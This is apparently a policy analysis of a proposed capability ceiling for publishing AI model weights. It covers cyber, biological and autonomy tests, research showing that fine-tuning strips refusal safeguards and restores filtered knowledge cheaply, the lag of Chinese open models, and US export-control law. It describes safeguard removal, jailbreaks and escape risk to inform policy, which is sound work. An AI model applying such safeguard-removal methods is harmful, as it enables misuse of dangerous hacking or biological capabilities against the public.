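Cyber tests are the closest to ready. A regulator could run a simulated attack hundreds of times, count the successes automatically and let the developer repeat the test. The test would still need networks with active defenders and a safety margin for open weights. Choosing the pass mark would remain a political judgement about how much defensive use to give up.

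Biological measures are less ready because exams, though quick, cannot justify a ban on their own, and trials with people are too slow to run for each release.

The autonomy measures are not ready to be used to decide whether a company may publish a model. Time horizons are least reliable for the strongest models, the best evidence on automated research is confidential, and OpenAI has no threshold for escape. Congress could require developers to report their findings on all three, as Trahan's revision would for AI research. In the meantime, a cyber ceiling would cover some of the models most able to escape.

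## Whether published weights can keep their safeguards

A developer can try to make a dangerous model safe enough to publish by building safeguards into its weights. If the safeguards last, officials can judge the model as published, and a very capable one might pass. If users can remove them, officials have to judge what the model could do without them, which makes the ceiling much stricter in practice.

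### Refusals do not survive

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, relays the view that refusal training is often a "wrapper" around abilities the model still has.

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 open models, five of which had extra defences, in *TamperBench* (2026). They gave the models' answers to harmful requests a harm score from 0 to 1, higher for more compliant, specific and convincing answers. They counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90 per cent of its score on a general test. For every model, at least one attack raised the harm score above 0.74.

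Designers often report that such defences withstand thousands of retraining steps (small adjustments to the weights). According to a review that Hossain and colleagues cite, the best last only several hundred steps when other researchers test them.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can rely only on the safeguards it built in beforehand. The model's refusals still discourage casual misuse, but officials should ignore them when deciding whether the model is under the capability ceiling.

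### The "Deep Ignorance" experiment

Researchers have tried two ways to make safeguards last longer. Data filtering removes dangerous material from the training text, so the model never learns it. Tamper-resistant training changes the model so that retraining restores a dangerous ability only slowly.

The best-known test of filtering is O'Brien, Casper and colleagues' *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text, and varied the filtering. Their strictest filter dropped every document containing two or more terms from a list drawn from papers on dual-use biology, which removed about 8 per cent of the documents in the main phase of training. A milder version used a second program to restore harmless documents in the final phase. Running that program took less than 1 per cent of the computing used for training.

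The researchers then tested the models on public questions about biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. They had to fix the test first, because a model could score 46 per cent by always choosing the longest answer. On a harder version, in which the models could not compare the answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

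The filtered models also held up well when the researchers retrained them for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times as much retraining as the best existing defences could withstand. Retraining on ordinary Wikipedia text did not bring the knowledge back either, so a company that adapts a filtered model for harmless work is unlikely to restore it by accident.

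These models were small and could not hold a conversation, and the questions tested facts rather than the ability to guide someone through a procedure. O'Brien and colleagues also acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms, since anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands more. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026), a later study, estimates that undoing the filter would cost less than $100 in computing.

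That estimate assumes the attacker already has suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues think obtaining it could be the real obstacle, because the relatively harmless materials and questions they used cost more than $200,000 to create. Dangerous material should be harder to assemble. That difficulty might stop a lone amateur, but it is a weak defence against a government or a well-funded group.

### Results from 2026

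Later studies all find that filtering works, and they mostly find that it works better in larger models, but their findings differ on how hard it is to undo.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because their models were too small to have dangerous abilities. They removed individual medical words and phrases from the training data. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, then predicted medical text only about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Removing whole documents, as O'Brien and colleagues did, was much less effective, and the resulting model matched an unfiltered one trained with about one-thirtieth of the computing power.

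They then measured how much medical text it took to restore the lost ability, and compared filtering with "unlearning", which tries to erase a subject from a finished model. Word-level filtering took 13 times as much text to undo as unlearning, but document filtering took only 1.5 times as much, a far smaller advantage than O'Brien and colleagues reported for it. The studies used different subjects, defences and measures, so this result does not refute theirs, but a regulator should not rely on the "more than ten times" figure.

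In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) added tamper-resistant training to filtering. At regular intervals during training, they adjusted the model to make it worse at predicting medical text. In their largest model, with about a billion weights, undoing this took 2.09 million tokens of medical text, about 20 times the 0.10 million needed with filtering alone. The improvement grew with the size of the model, but 2.09 million tokens is still only roughly the length of 20 novels, or about 0.01 per cent of the model's training text.

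Maiwald and colleagues, some of whom work at Britain's AI Security Institute, tested filtering by removing viral proteins from the data used to train protein-sequence models with up to 3 billion weights. Larger models usually predict the effects of mutations better. With the filter, increasing model size produced only about a third of the usual improvement for viral proteins but nearly all of it for other proteins. However, most of this reduction came from a single family of viruses, and some other families showed almost none. Restoring the largest model's general skill with viral proteins cost between $47 and $79 in computing, given access to the missing data.

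In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tried to confine each sensitive subject to its own removable part of the model, so that a developer could leave out the virology part, for example, when publishing the weights. In tests on models of up to 5 billion weights, those with parts removed performed much like models trained on filtered data. The method also worked better than filtering when half of the training text had no labels marking sensitive documents. But the researchers tested whether retraining could restore the removed abilities using only about half a million tokens per subject, and they expect a more determined attacker to recover some of the ability.

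All of these models are much smaller than the best open ones. Beam has about 500 billion weights, a hundred times as many as the largest model in Roland and colleagues' study. The trend with size is encouraging, but nobody has published a test of whether it continues to models as large as Beam.

Open developers may not yet be filtering training data for the most serious dangers. Reflection AI says it filtered duplicates, personal data and sexual content out of Beam's training text, and it describes filters for individual harms as future work. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers had mentioned filtering for harmful content but none had given precise details of what they removed or how they checked the result. A regulator would need those details to give a developer credit for filtering.

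### Supplying what the model never learned

A filtered model can still use dangerous information if someone gives it a document to read. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions, each based on the summary of a biology paper. The filtered models answered well when given the summaries. Another defence, circuit breaking, disrupts how a model processes a dangerous subject, and it stopped the models from using the summaries this way. But none of the defences they tested, alone or combined, withstood both retraining and supplied documents.

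The researchers point out that a person who can find the right paper could also read it without a model, so the model may add little. That is reasonable for a single fact, but a beginner who finds 50 technical papers might still need a model to explain them and work out which steps matter. The test used one question and one summary at a time, so it does not show whether a filtered model could do that.

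### Why the method suits biology better than hacking

Filtering works best when the dangerous knowledge is precise and appears in few documents. Much of the knowledge specific to making a pathogen is like that, and most users will never need it, but vaccine research draws on some of the same material. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiment, suppressing medical knowledge also made the models somewhat worse at biology.

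Hacking is much harder to separate from useful work. *CyberDualEval* (2026) tests models on 430 software flaws in three stages: explaining each flaw, demonstrating it and exploiting it. For one flaw in PHP, the explanation describes how poor error handling could let a program write outside its own memory. The demonstration makes PHP crash, and the exploit runs an attacker's code or gains access. A programmer repairing PHP needs the explanation and probably the demonstration, and a model that can provide both already has much of the knowledge needed for the exploit.

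A developer could filter hacking manuals out of the training data, but a useful programming model still has to learn how software works and fails. Leicht and Phillips-Robins note that Mythos's advanced hacking skill emerged from training in software engineering. Roland and colleagues isolated "cybersecurity", which they defined as research papers on the subject, and measured how well a model predicted such papers. The model kept its ordinary programming knowledge, so it might still have been able to find a software flaw. Roland and colleagues warn that a clean separation may be impossible when harmful and useful abilities overlap heavily.

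Filtering also looks unpromising against autonomy risk. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it can remove precise knowledge but not general tendencies, such as producing abusive text or going along with harmful requests. A tendency to escape control would probably also remain after filtering. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly concludes that filtering seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrow behaviours.

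### Closed models can be misused too

Technical work supports MacCarthy's point in Tech Policy Press that people can also defeat the safeguards on closed models. Companies that host models often run separate programs to screen requests and answers, and Rathi and Radford note that people have found ways around them that take few resources. Hossain and colleagues describe harmful training data designed to pass the checks that companies apply to customers' retraining jobs.

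Open and closed models therefore differ only in degree, but the difference is large. Every attempt to misuse a hosted model goes through the company's servers, where staff may notice it, and a fix protects against anyone who later tries the same method. With published weights, one skilled person can remove the safeguards and share the altered model with everyone else. A hosting company can also combine a filtered model with a database of sensitive knowledge that only trusted customers may use, as O'Brien and colleagues suggest. Anyone could supply the same documents to an open model.

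These advantages depend on the company monitoring its service and acting on what it finds. A badly monitored hosted model could be more dangerous than a well-filtered open one, so closed models would still need rules even with a ceiling on open weights.

### A possibly prohibitive bar

Leicht and Phillips-Robins write in their Lawfare essay *The Next Mythos Moments* that government officials reviewing a closed model can count its safeguards in its favour. But attackers can remove an open model's safeguards, so the threshold for releasing it "may be prohibitively high".

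Suppose Heron 2 and a closed rival could give a beginner the same help with a pathogen. The rival might pass the review because its developer blocks such requests and monitors its customers. Heron 2 would fail even if it refused every dangerous request during testing. Publishing Heron 2 would be riskier, though its developer would understandably complain that equally capable models had received different treatment.

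The number of models the bar would stop depends on where the ceiling is set. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Thinking Machines' Inkling both passed their developers' own worst-case fine-tuning tests, so the bar would not have stopped them. It would stop a model whose dangerous ability is above the ceiling, unless the developer could keep the model from acquiring that ability.

Leicht and Phillips-Robins fear that officials without suitable tests would simply stop an open model that frightened them. They want CAISI to develop such tests but do not propose a pass mark.

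### A result that would justify publication

Suppose a law sets the ceiling for biological capability at a score of 50 on an agreed set of tests, and Heron 2 scores 65 when its developer trains it on unfiltered text. A second version, trained without the dangerous material, scores 20. The low score is promising, but it was measured before anyone tried to restore the missing knowledge.

Independent testers should then retrain the filtered version on good biological data, give it relevant documents and specialist software, and record the best score they can get. If officials want a safety margin of 10 points, that score must be below 40. The developer could publish the weights if the score were 35, even though the unfiltered version is well above the ceiling. If the score were 45, the developer would have to offer hosted access instead or wait, as under staged release.

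The testers' budget matters as much as the pass mark. OpenAI assumed an attacker with millions of dollars' worth of computing when it tested gpt-oss, while a single retraining run in the "Deep Ignorance" study would cost about $50. A filter that withstands a $50 attack might fail against a $5,000 one. The law should state which attackers the ceiling is meant to stop, and testers should spend at least as much as those attackers could.

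Under a law based on marginal risk instead of a fixed score, the filtered Heron 2 could pass if, after retraining, it was no more dangerous than the best existing open model given the same retraining, and no cheaper or easier to use for harm.

None of the filtering studies described here provides strong enough evidence to rely on filtering for a highly capable model. They used small models and mostly harmless substitutes for the real danger, and where researchers calculated the cost of restoring the ability that filtering had removed, it was below $100. Until a filter passes a much harder test, officials should assume that a filtered model exceeds the ceiling if its unfiltered version does.

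The same procedure could work for hacking, with the simulated company network in place of the biology tests. But a version of Heron 2 that still could not break into the network after determined retraining would probably also be bad at programming, and its developer might prefer to sell hosted access to the original.

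## What an American ceiling achieves while Chinese weights stay available

Keeping Heron 2's weights private would protect people only until someone else published a model with the same abilities. Opponents of a ceiling expect a Chinese company to do so soon. On this view, an American ceiling reduces risk only by delaying public access to a dangerous capability, and a short delay may not be worth what American developers would lose.

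### How far Chinese open models trail

The best evidence on a dangerous capability comes from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. AISI matched each open model to a closed model that performed about as well, then counted the months between their releases. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months earlier, in February. On The Last Ones, the simulated 32-step attack, it got as far as Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. AISI treats the seven-month figure as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulations than short tasks.

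Estimates from other groups are similar. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put the open-weight lag at about four months. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, from December, found that China's best models score about as well across dozens of tests as American models did six and a half months earlier.

An average over many tests can hide a large gap in one skill, as it does for Kimi K3. Rogin and Frankel's *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI* reports that when Moonshot released the model in July, it was only three points behind the best closed American model on a widely used index of general ability. It was much further behind at hacking. In a joint test by AISI and CAISI, it scored 32.2 per cent on ExploitBench, against 76.2 per cent for the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier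 US models by a wide margin*. The American models took full control of the target in 20 of the 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 never did.

Kimi K3's lag on The Last Ones depends on the measure. It completed 17 steps on average, about as many as Opus 4.6, which came out five months earlier. But it also finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, only three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. It helped with the attacks without objecting, so a criminal would not have to remove any safeguards first.

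AISI warns that the comparison behind its estimate used closed models from before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Those two models brought some of the largest jumps in hacking skill AISI had measured, and Chinese developers may take longer to match them. AISI also warns that the estimate covers only hacking. Kimi K3 outscores human experts on biology exams, but nobody seems to have published a similar estimate of the lag in biology.

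### How much time a ceiling buys

Suppose a closed model reaches a dangerous capability at month 0. Without a ceiling, an American laboratory would publish weights with that capability at month 1, and a Chinese one would do so at month 4. The ceiling would delay public access by three months. If the Chinese release came first, the ceiling would not delay access at all.

| American release without a ceiling | Comparable Chinese release | Time the ceiling buys |
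|---|---|---|
| Month 1 | Month 4 | 3 months |
| Month 1 | Month 7 | 6 months |
| Month 3 | Month 4 | 1 month |
| Month 4 or later | Month 4 | None |
| Month 1 | Never | Until another developer publishes, or someone steals the weights |

How much time a ceiling gains depends as much on the American release date as on the Chinese one, and few American companies release open weights just a month after the frontier models. Reflection AI released Beam in November, four months after Kimi K3, and Beam had no clear lead over Kimi K3 on SecureBio's exams. By that measure, blocking Beam would have gained almost no time.

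Mythos Preview is a very different case, because Kimi K3 still fell short of its hacking skill in July. By choosing not to publish the weights in April, Anthropic kept open weights with that level of skill unavailable for more than three months. A ceiling would force the same delay on a developer that wanted to publish such a model, so it would serve more to prevent a rare early release than to slow ordinary ones.

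### What defenders can do in three months

AISI calls the lag "preparation time" for defenders who have access to the strongest closed models. Suppose a new model can break into 200 clinics through flaws in their software. The software suppliers get early access at month 0, and their fixes protect 30 more clinics each month. If the weights come out at month 1, 170 clinics are still exposed, compared with 80 if they come out at month 4.

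If nobody gives the suppliers access, all 200 clinics are exposed on either date, and the ceiling only postpones the attacks. A ceiling on weights therefore works much better alongside a programme that gives defenders the model early. Some Chinese developers already do a little of this. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Z.ai warned organisations about flaws in their systems before it published GLM-5.3 in August.

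Three months is a short time in biosecurity. The Counterfactual's *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable* (2026) cites the illegal laboratory that police and the FBI raided in a Las Vegas house in January 2026. The authorities had known since 2023 that a similar laboratory in California might have links to Las Vegas, but they found the house only after a separate tip three years later. A ceiling that delays the danger by three months could still matter a great deal if the danger is a pandemic.

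### Whether American weights speed up Chinese ones

The calculation so far assumes that the Chinese release date doesn't depend on what Americans do. But Chinese developers can study American weights and build on them. NTIA's *Geopolitical considerations*, a chapter of its 2024 report, noted that leading laboratories had already used the architecture and training process of Meta's Llama 2 to build models with similar capabilities. If Chinese developers would take five months instead of four without American weights to learn from, the ceiling produces a delay of four months instead of three.

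This argument has weakened since 2024 because the strongest open models are now mostly Chinese. The Manhattan Institute points out that some of the largest American open releases of 2026 are built on Chinese models. A ceiling on weights also wouldn't stop Chinese developers from learning from closed models through distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Kratsios has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to build Kimi K3, and in September the NSA and other agencies warned of "industrial-scale" distillation by Chinese firms.

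However, distillation may pass on dangerous skills less well than others. The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3 is good at programming and poor at hacking because Anthropic's safety filters block advanced hacking requests, so Claude's answers would have contained little for Moonshot to copy. This is only one possible explanation, but if it is right, publishing the weights of a model like Mythos would remove that barrier, since a Chinese laboratory could strip out the refusals and generate as many examples of attacks as it wanted.

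### China's own limits on open release

Beijing could lengthen the delay far more than Washington could, by stopping Chinese companies from publishing model weights. Tech Policy Press' *Will China crack down on open weight models* argued in August that Beijing clearly has the power to do this, and so must not have considered DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. The government also has good reasons to allow open releases, which, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing signals tiered governance of open weight models*, let developers around the world improve Chinese models and so partly make up for China's shortage of advanced chips.

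China's Commerce Ministry nevertheless met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in early July to discuss curbing foreign access to their most advanced models, possibly by barring public release, according to a Reuters report cited in The Wire China (2026). Nine days after Reuters revealed the talks, Xi Jinping gave a speech in Shanghai encouraging open source.

On 16 October the ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) explains that a company would need a licence to export the weights of a model that meets any one of three conditions:

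- training took at least 10^26 operations;
- the model has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks in the world's top ten in certain capabilities.

No released Chinese model is thought to have reached the compute threshold, which is the same as in several American bills. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) puts the largest at about 2 × 10^25 operations. Four Chinese models, including Kimi K3, exceed the parameter threshold. The top-ten condition could cover many more, because the draft does not specify a ranking body and accepts rankings on anything from safety to the number of requests a model receives.

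China's draft export controls have two large exceptions for open models. Anything already public is exempt, so Kimi K3 would stay available. According to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, new open releases could receive automatic licences, which would let them proceed once the company had registered. If officials grant these licences generously, Chinese releases will arrive about as quickly as before. ChinaTalk notes that companies have a reason to publish their largest models before the controls become final, so releases could even speed up for a while.

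The licensing rules were still a draft in late November, but a temporary duty to register exports took effect on 16 October. It covers companies that license a listed model's weights to foreign users, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax completed registration for open release within days. An account linked to state television said AI companies could keep selling their products "as usual", according to Stan's *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (2026).

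Chinese companies' next moves suggest that they took the proposal more seriously than that. Ding and Anderson reported in November that Alibaba had launched its newest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. Tencent reduced the hacking skills of its Hy4 model before release, and Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. If other developers follow, Chinese open models will take longer to match the best closed models at hacking, and an American ceiling would provide more time. But a single company would undo this by publishing a fully capable model.

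### Whether restraint could lead to an agreement

Some supporters hope that an American ceiling would make it easier to ask China for one. Washington can hardly object to dangerous Chinese weights while leaving its own companies free to publish equally dangerous ones. A mutual limit on publication would also be easier to monitor than a limit on training, because each government could download and test any model the other country's companies released. But a government could prove a violation only after the weights were public.

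China's draft controls offer some hope of a shared safety rule. The Commerce Ministry said that criminals and other non-state groups could use certain AI technologies to attack critical systems, which is close to the American case for a ceiling. But ChinaTalk thinks the controls on frontier weights are mainly meant to protect Chinese companies' intellectual property. A government with that motive might restrict exports to foreign rivals but still have little interest in a shared rule.

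Beijing also proposed its controls without an American ceiling to copy, so American restraint may not be necessary for China to limit its own models. Trump and Xi had scheduled a summit in Washington for September, but it appears to have produced no public agreement to limit open weights.

### Acting against Chinese weights

The United States could also try to restrict Chinese models directly. *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable*, whose author signs as Sophie, sets out four classes of American action against biological risk from open weights. All but one, called Level 4, would depend on the government finding that open models pose an unacceptable risk, for instance after standard tests. Sophie hopes that better safeguards will make these actions unnecessary.

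Such a condition protects harmless models from a panic, but CAISI's finding would probably come late. Chinese developers have no duty to send their models to American testers before publication, so CAISI might have to start testing on the day the weights are published.

In July 2026 the White House favoured banning particular Chinese models over a blanket ban, according to a New York Times report summarised in The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*. The Times also reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were privately lobbying for restrictions on Chinese open models. Amodei replied in an Anthropic statement that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and that he did not consider bans on Chinese models useful.

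Selective bans would be hard to enforce because people adapt and republish open models. The Manhattan Institute counts 151,448 models on Hugging Face derived from Qwen alone. A ban on one Qwen model would also have to cover the models derived from it, which officials would have to recognise under new names. As with the ban MacCarthy proposes, ordinary companies would mostly obey, but criminals could still get copies.

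The bans would therefore do more to reduce American companies' dependence on Chinese models than to prevent misuse. They would not change when a dangerous capability becomes public, so they would not extend the delay from a ceiling. Chip controls might extend it, because they affect how soon Chinese developers can train the next model. 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States has about 16 times China's AI computing power and argues that China could not keep up without American help. Khawam likewise thinks export controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints.

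### Whether a ceiling would hand China the open market

Opponents fear that an American ceiling would leave Chinese companies to supply the world's open models. Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* calls policies that hold back American open-weight development the greatest single potential threat to American leadership in AI. Chinese models already have a small lead on Hugging Face, with 41 per cent of downloads between February 2025 and February 2026 compared with 36.5 per cent for American models, according to the Manhattan Institute. Countries allied with the United States also use Chinese models. Rakuten AI 3.0, a Japanese model partly funded by the government, is built on DeepSeek V3, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*.

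Sudden restrictions can also make American suppliers look unreliable. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* argues that the Commerce Department's June order against Mythos 5 and Fable 5 helped Chinese open-weight developers and showed foreign customers that Washington had a "kill switch". But those were hosted models, and a ceiling could not take away weights that customers already had.

A shift to Chinese models could create security problems of its own. In CAISI's 2025 tests, agents built on DeepSeek's models were on average 12 times as likely to be hijacked as agents built on leading American ones. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss resisted hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model, so openness itself was not the cause. If a ceiling pushed hospitals from American open models to less secure Chinese ones, it could make their agents easier to hijack while reducing another kind of cyber risk.

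How many users would switch to Chinese models depends on how the ceiling works. Under a fixed ceiling, Chinese open models could keep improving while American ones could not, and the gap would widen every year. Congress could avoid this with a ceiling that lifts once a comparable foreign model is public. If an American laboratory is ready to release a model in month 1 and a Chinese laboratory releases a comparable one in month 4, the ceiling delays the American release by three months. The developer loses sales during that time, while the public is protected from misuse of the model. Withholding the American model after month 4 would add little protection, provided that officials check that it is no easier to misuse than the Chinese one.

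Users also have reason to worry about relying on China. In *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, read the October draft as a possible shift away from Beijing's long support for open weights and considered what it would mean for AI sovereignty, a country's control over the AI it depends on. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, thinks Beijing is making clear that it can cut off the supply but is not doing so. If Beijing held back its strongest weights, an American ceiling would gain more time and hurt American developers less, because their customers would have no stronger Chinese model to switch to.

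## Which legal powers could stop a release

Any ceiling needs a law that lets officials enforce it, and Congress has not passed one. For now the government's best tool is export-control law, which covers software and technical information as well as goods. The Commerce Department used it in June 2026 to make Anthropic withdraw two hosted models. The department would find it harder to stop a release of open weights, because the export regulations do not cover published material and a developer could claim a free-speech right to publish.

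### The 2025 rule on model weights

BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that administers export controls, has written only one rule aimed at model weights, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. The rule mostly concerned chips, but Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) explains that it also created a control category called ECCN 4E091. It covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, roughly twice as many as the most advanced models then used. A company would have needed a licence to send such weights to any country, and BIS would normally have refused one if the recipient was headquartered outside the United States and 18 partners such as Japan and Britain.

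BIS left open weights out of its licence requirement entirely. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) gives the practical reason that nobody can contain weights once they are public. That is a good reason not to try to control copies that are already public, but it doesn't explain why BIS left developers free to publish them. Oddly, a company would have needed a licence to send its weights to one bank in India, but not to put the same file online for everybody.

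Strong open models would also have loosened the control on closed ones. The rule exempted a closed model if its training took fewer operations than a developer would need to match the best open model. If matching that open model took 3 × 10^26 operations, companies could have exported any closed model trained with fewer. A company could also have retrained an open model and kept the result private without falling under the rule, as long as the extra training did not exceed 2.5 × 10^25 operations or a quarter of the combined total, whichever was higher. A company that started from Heron 2, whose training took 2 × 10^26 operations, could have added about 6.7 × 10^25.

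The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. BIS formally rescinded it through a new rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The new rule restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in foreign data centres but does not control the publication of weights. In early December, no export rule limited model weights, though BIS could still restrict a single company by letter.

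### Why publication ends export control

Section 734.7 of the export regulations puts "published" technology and software outside the rules. Material counts as published once the public can get it without restrictions on sharing it further, for example from an open website. Weights that anyone may download and share fit that description, but those whose licence limits who may receive a copy might not.

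A model that is finished but still private is a harder case. Suppose Heron 2's developer plans to upload the weights on 1 April, and BIS tells it on 25 March that it needs an export licence. The weights are unpublished on 25 March, so the regulations cover them. But the company could argue that uploading the weights publishes them, so the regulations no longer apply by the time a foreigner downloads them. BIS would answer that making the file available to foreigners is the export, and that the company needed a licence before uploading it.

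Long-standing practice favours the company. A scientist who would need a licence to email unpublished technical data to a colleague in Beijing can generally publish the same data in a journal without one. BIS can require a licence by letter only for items the regulations cover, so a letter may not be enough to override the exclusion for published information. No court seems to have decided this question for model weights.

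BIS would have a stronger legal position if it changed the exclusion. The regulations already control some published encryption software and certain files for making guns, even when they are posted online. BIS could add weights above a stated level of capability to these exceptions. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) suggests that BIS could list the technical features of worrying models in a temporary control category, 0Y521. With both changes, the Commerce Department could create something close to a capability ceiling without a new law, though a developer could challenge it in court.

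The president's emergency economic powers are a weaker alternative. They are the legal basis for most American sanctions and cover some transactions that export controls do not. But Congress has barred their use against "informational materials", as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out. Officials cannot remove that limit themselves, though they could amend section 734.7.

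The ENFORCE Act would have settled some of these questions by giving the Commerce Department express power over exports of AI systems. Representative Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican, introduced it in May 2024, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it, but it never became law. A court might take its failure as evidence that the department lacks this power, though weak evidence, because Congress often tries to clarify powers that an agency already has.

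### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Reddie reports that a researcher at Amazon found a jailbreak that might let attackers use Fable 5's hacking skills, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the administration about it. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), the company had about 90 minutes to comply.

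Lutnick had sent an is-informed letter, a notice to one company that a named export now needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the department regularly sends such letters to chip companies about particular Chinese customers and does not publish them. This one was much broader, requiring a licence before any foreign person anywhere, including foreign employees at Anthropic's American offices, could have either model. Heal Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the requirement would last until BIS changed or withdrew it.

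Lutnick cited two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the regulations lets BIS require a licence when an export might reach the military-intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Neither was an obvious basis for a ban that also applied to Canadian civilians. In a letter from the Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026), four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had followed the public-notice process for controlling an emerging technology and whether open-weight models with similar abilities remained unrestricted.

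Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the company would obey the order but thought it was a misunderstanding. The company said it had seen the jailbreak find only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. Because Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans, it shut both models down for everyone.

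The department relented in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5, after the department had examined "diversion risks", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He lifted the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing it. DW reported that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks and to cooperate with the government. Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July.

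Anthropic never challenged the order in court. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. The order ended a week later, which left the court with much less reason to rule on it.

### What the order shows about open weights

The biggest weakness in the government's case in June was that Anthropic had not sent its models anywhere. Users of Fable 5 send prompts and receive answers, while the weights stay on the company's servers. Mayer Brown notes that BIS told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export. The government could reply that distillation lets foreign companies copy a model's abilities anyway. But this would probably not be enough, according to *Harvard Law Review*, because BIS has said that potential access to a technology does not count as releasing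 it.

That problem mostly disappears with open weights, because people who download a model receive the technology itself. *Harvard Law Review* says giving someone access to weights probably counts as a release. The finding about military intelligence would also be easier to defend, because Chinese and Russian agencies can use a public download page like anyone else.

Under the order, Anthropic could have applied for a licence for a particular foreign customer. A company that wants to publish weights cannot name the recipients, so requiring a licence for foreigners amounts to a ban on publication. The company could still give the weights to Americans whose identity it had checked, but the model would then no longer be open.

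The June order is poor evidence that officials could stop an open release. It came three days after launch, which was early enough only because Anthropic could switch the models off. Officials need to control only the developer before an open model is uploaded, but afterwards they would need other chokepoints, as Khawam argues. The most likely are the companies that host the model file or rent out the computers to run it.

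The order may still have made open developers more cautious. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House hearing in July that companies now know about the "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of models, according to S&P Global (2026). A developer with government contracts might delay a release after one phone call, even if its lawyers expected to win in court.

### Whether weights are speech

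The First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict speech, and courts are most suspicious of prior restraint, which means forbidding speech before it happens instead of punishing it afterwards. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, because the government had not justified such a restraint. Anyone ordered not to upload weights would rely on that principle, but a court would first have to decide whether uploading weights is speech.

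The closest cases concern encryption, which the United States once controlled as a weapon. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program, and officials told him he needed an export licence. In 1999 a federal appeals court in California ruled for him. The judges held that programmers use source code to express ideas, and that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint because it gave officials too much discretion and applicants too little protection. The court later withdrew the decision so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the government then relaxed its rules and the panel never ruled.

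Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his website for a course. In his case, another appeals court agreed in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code. It did not strike down the export rules, but sent the case back to a lower court and said that judges must also consider what code does and the government's interest in national security. In 2001 a third appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, even though it accepted that the code was partly speech.

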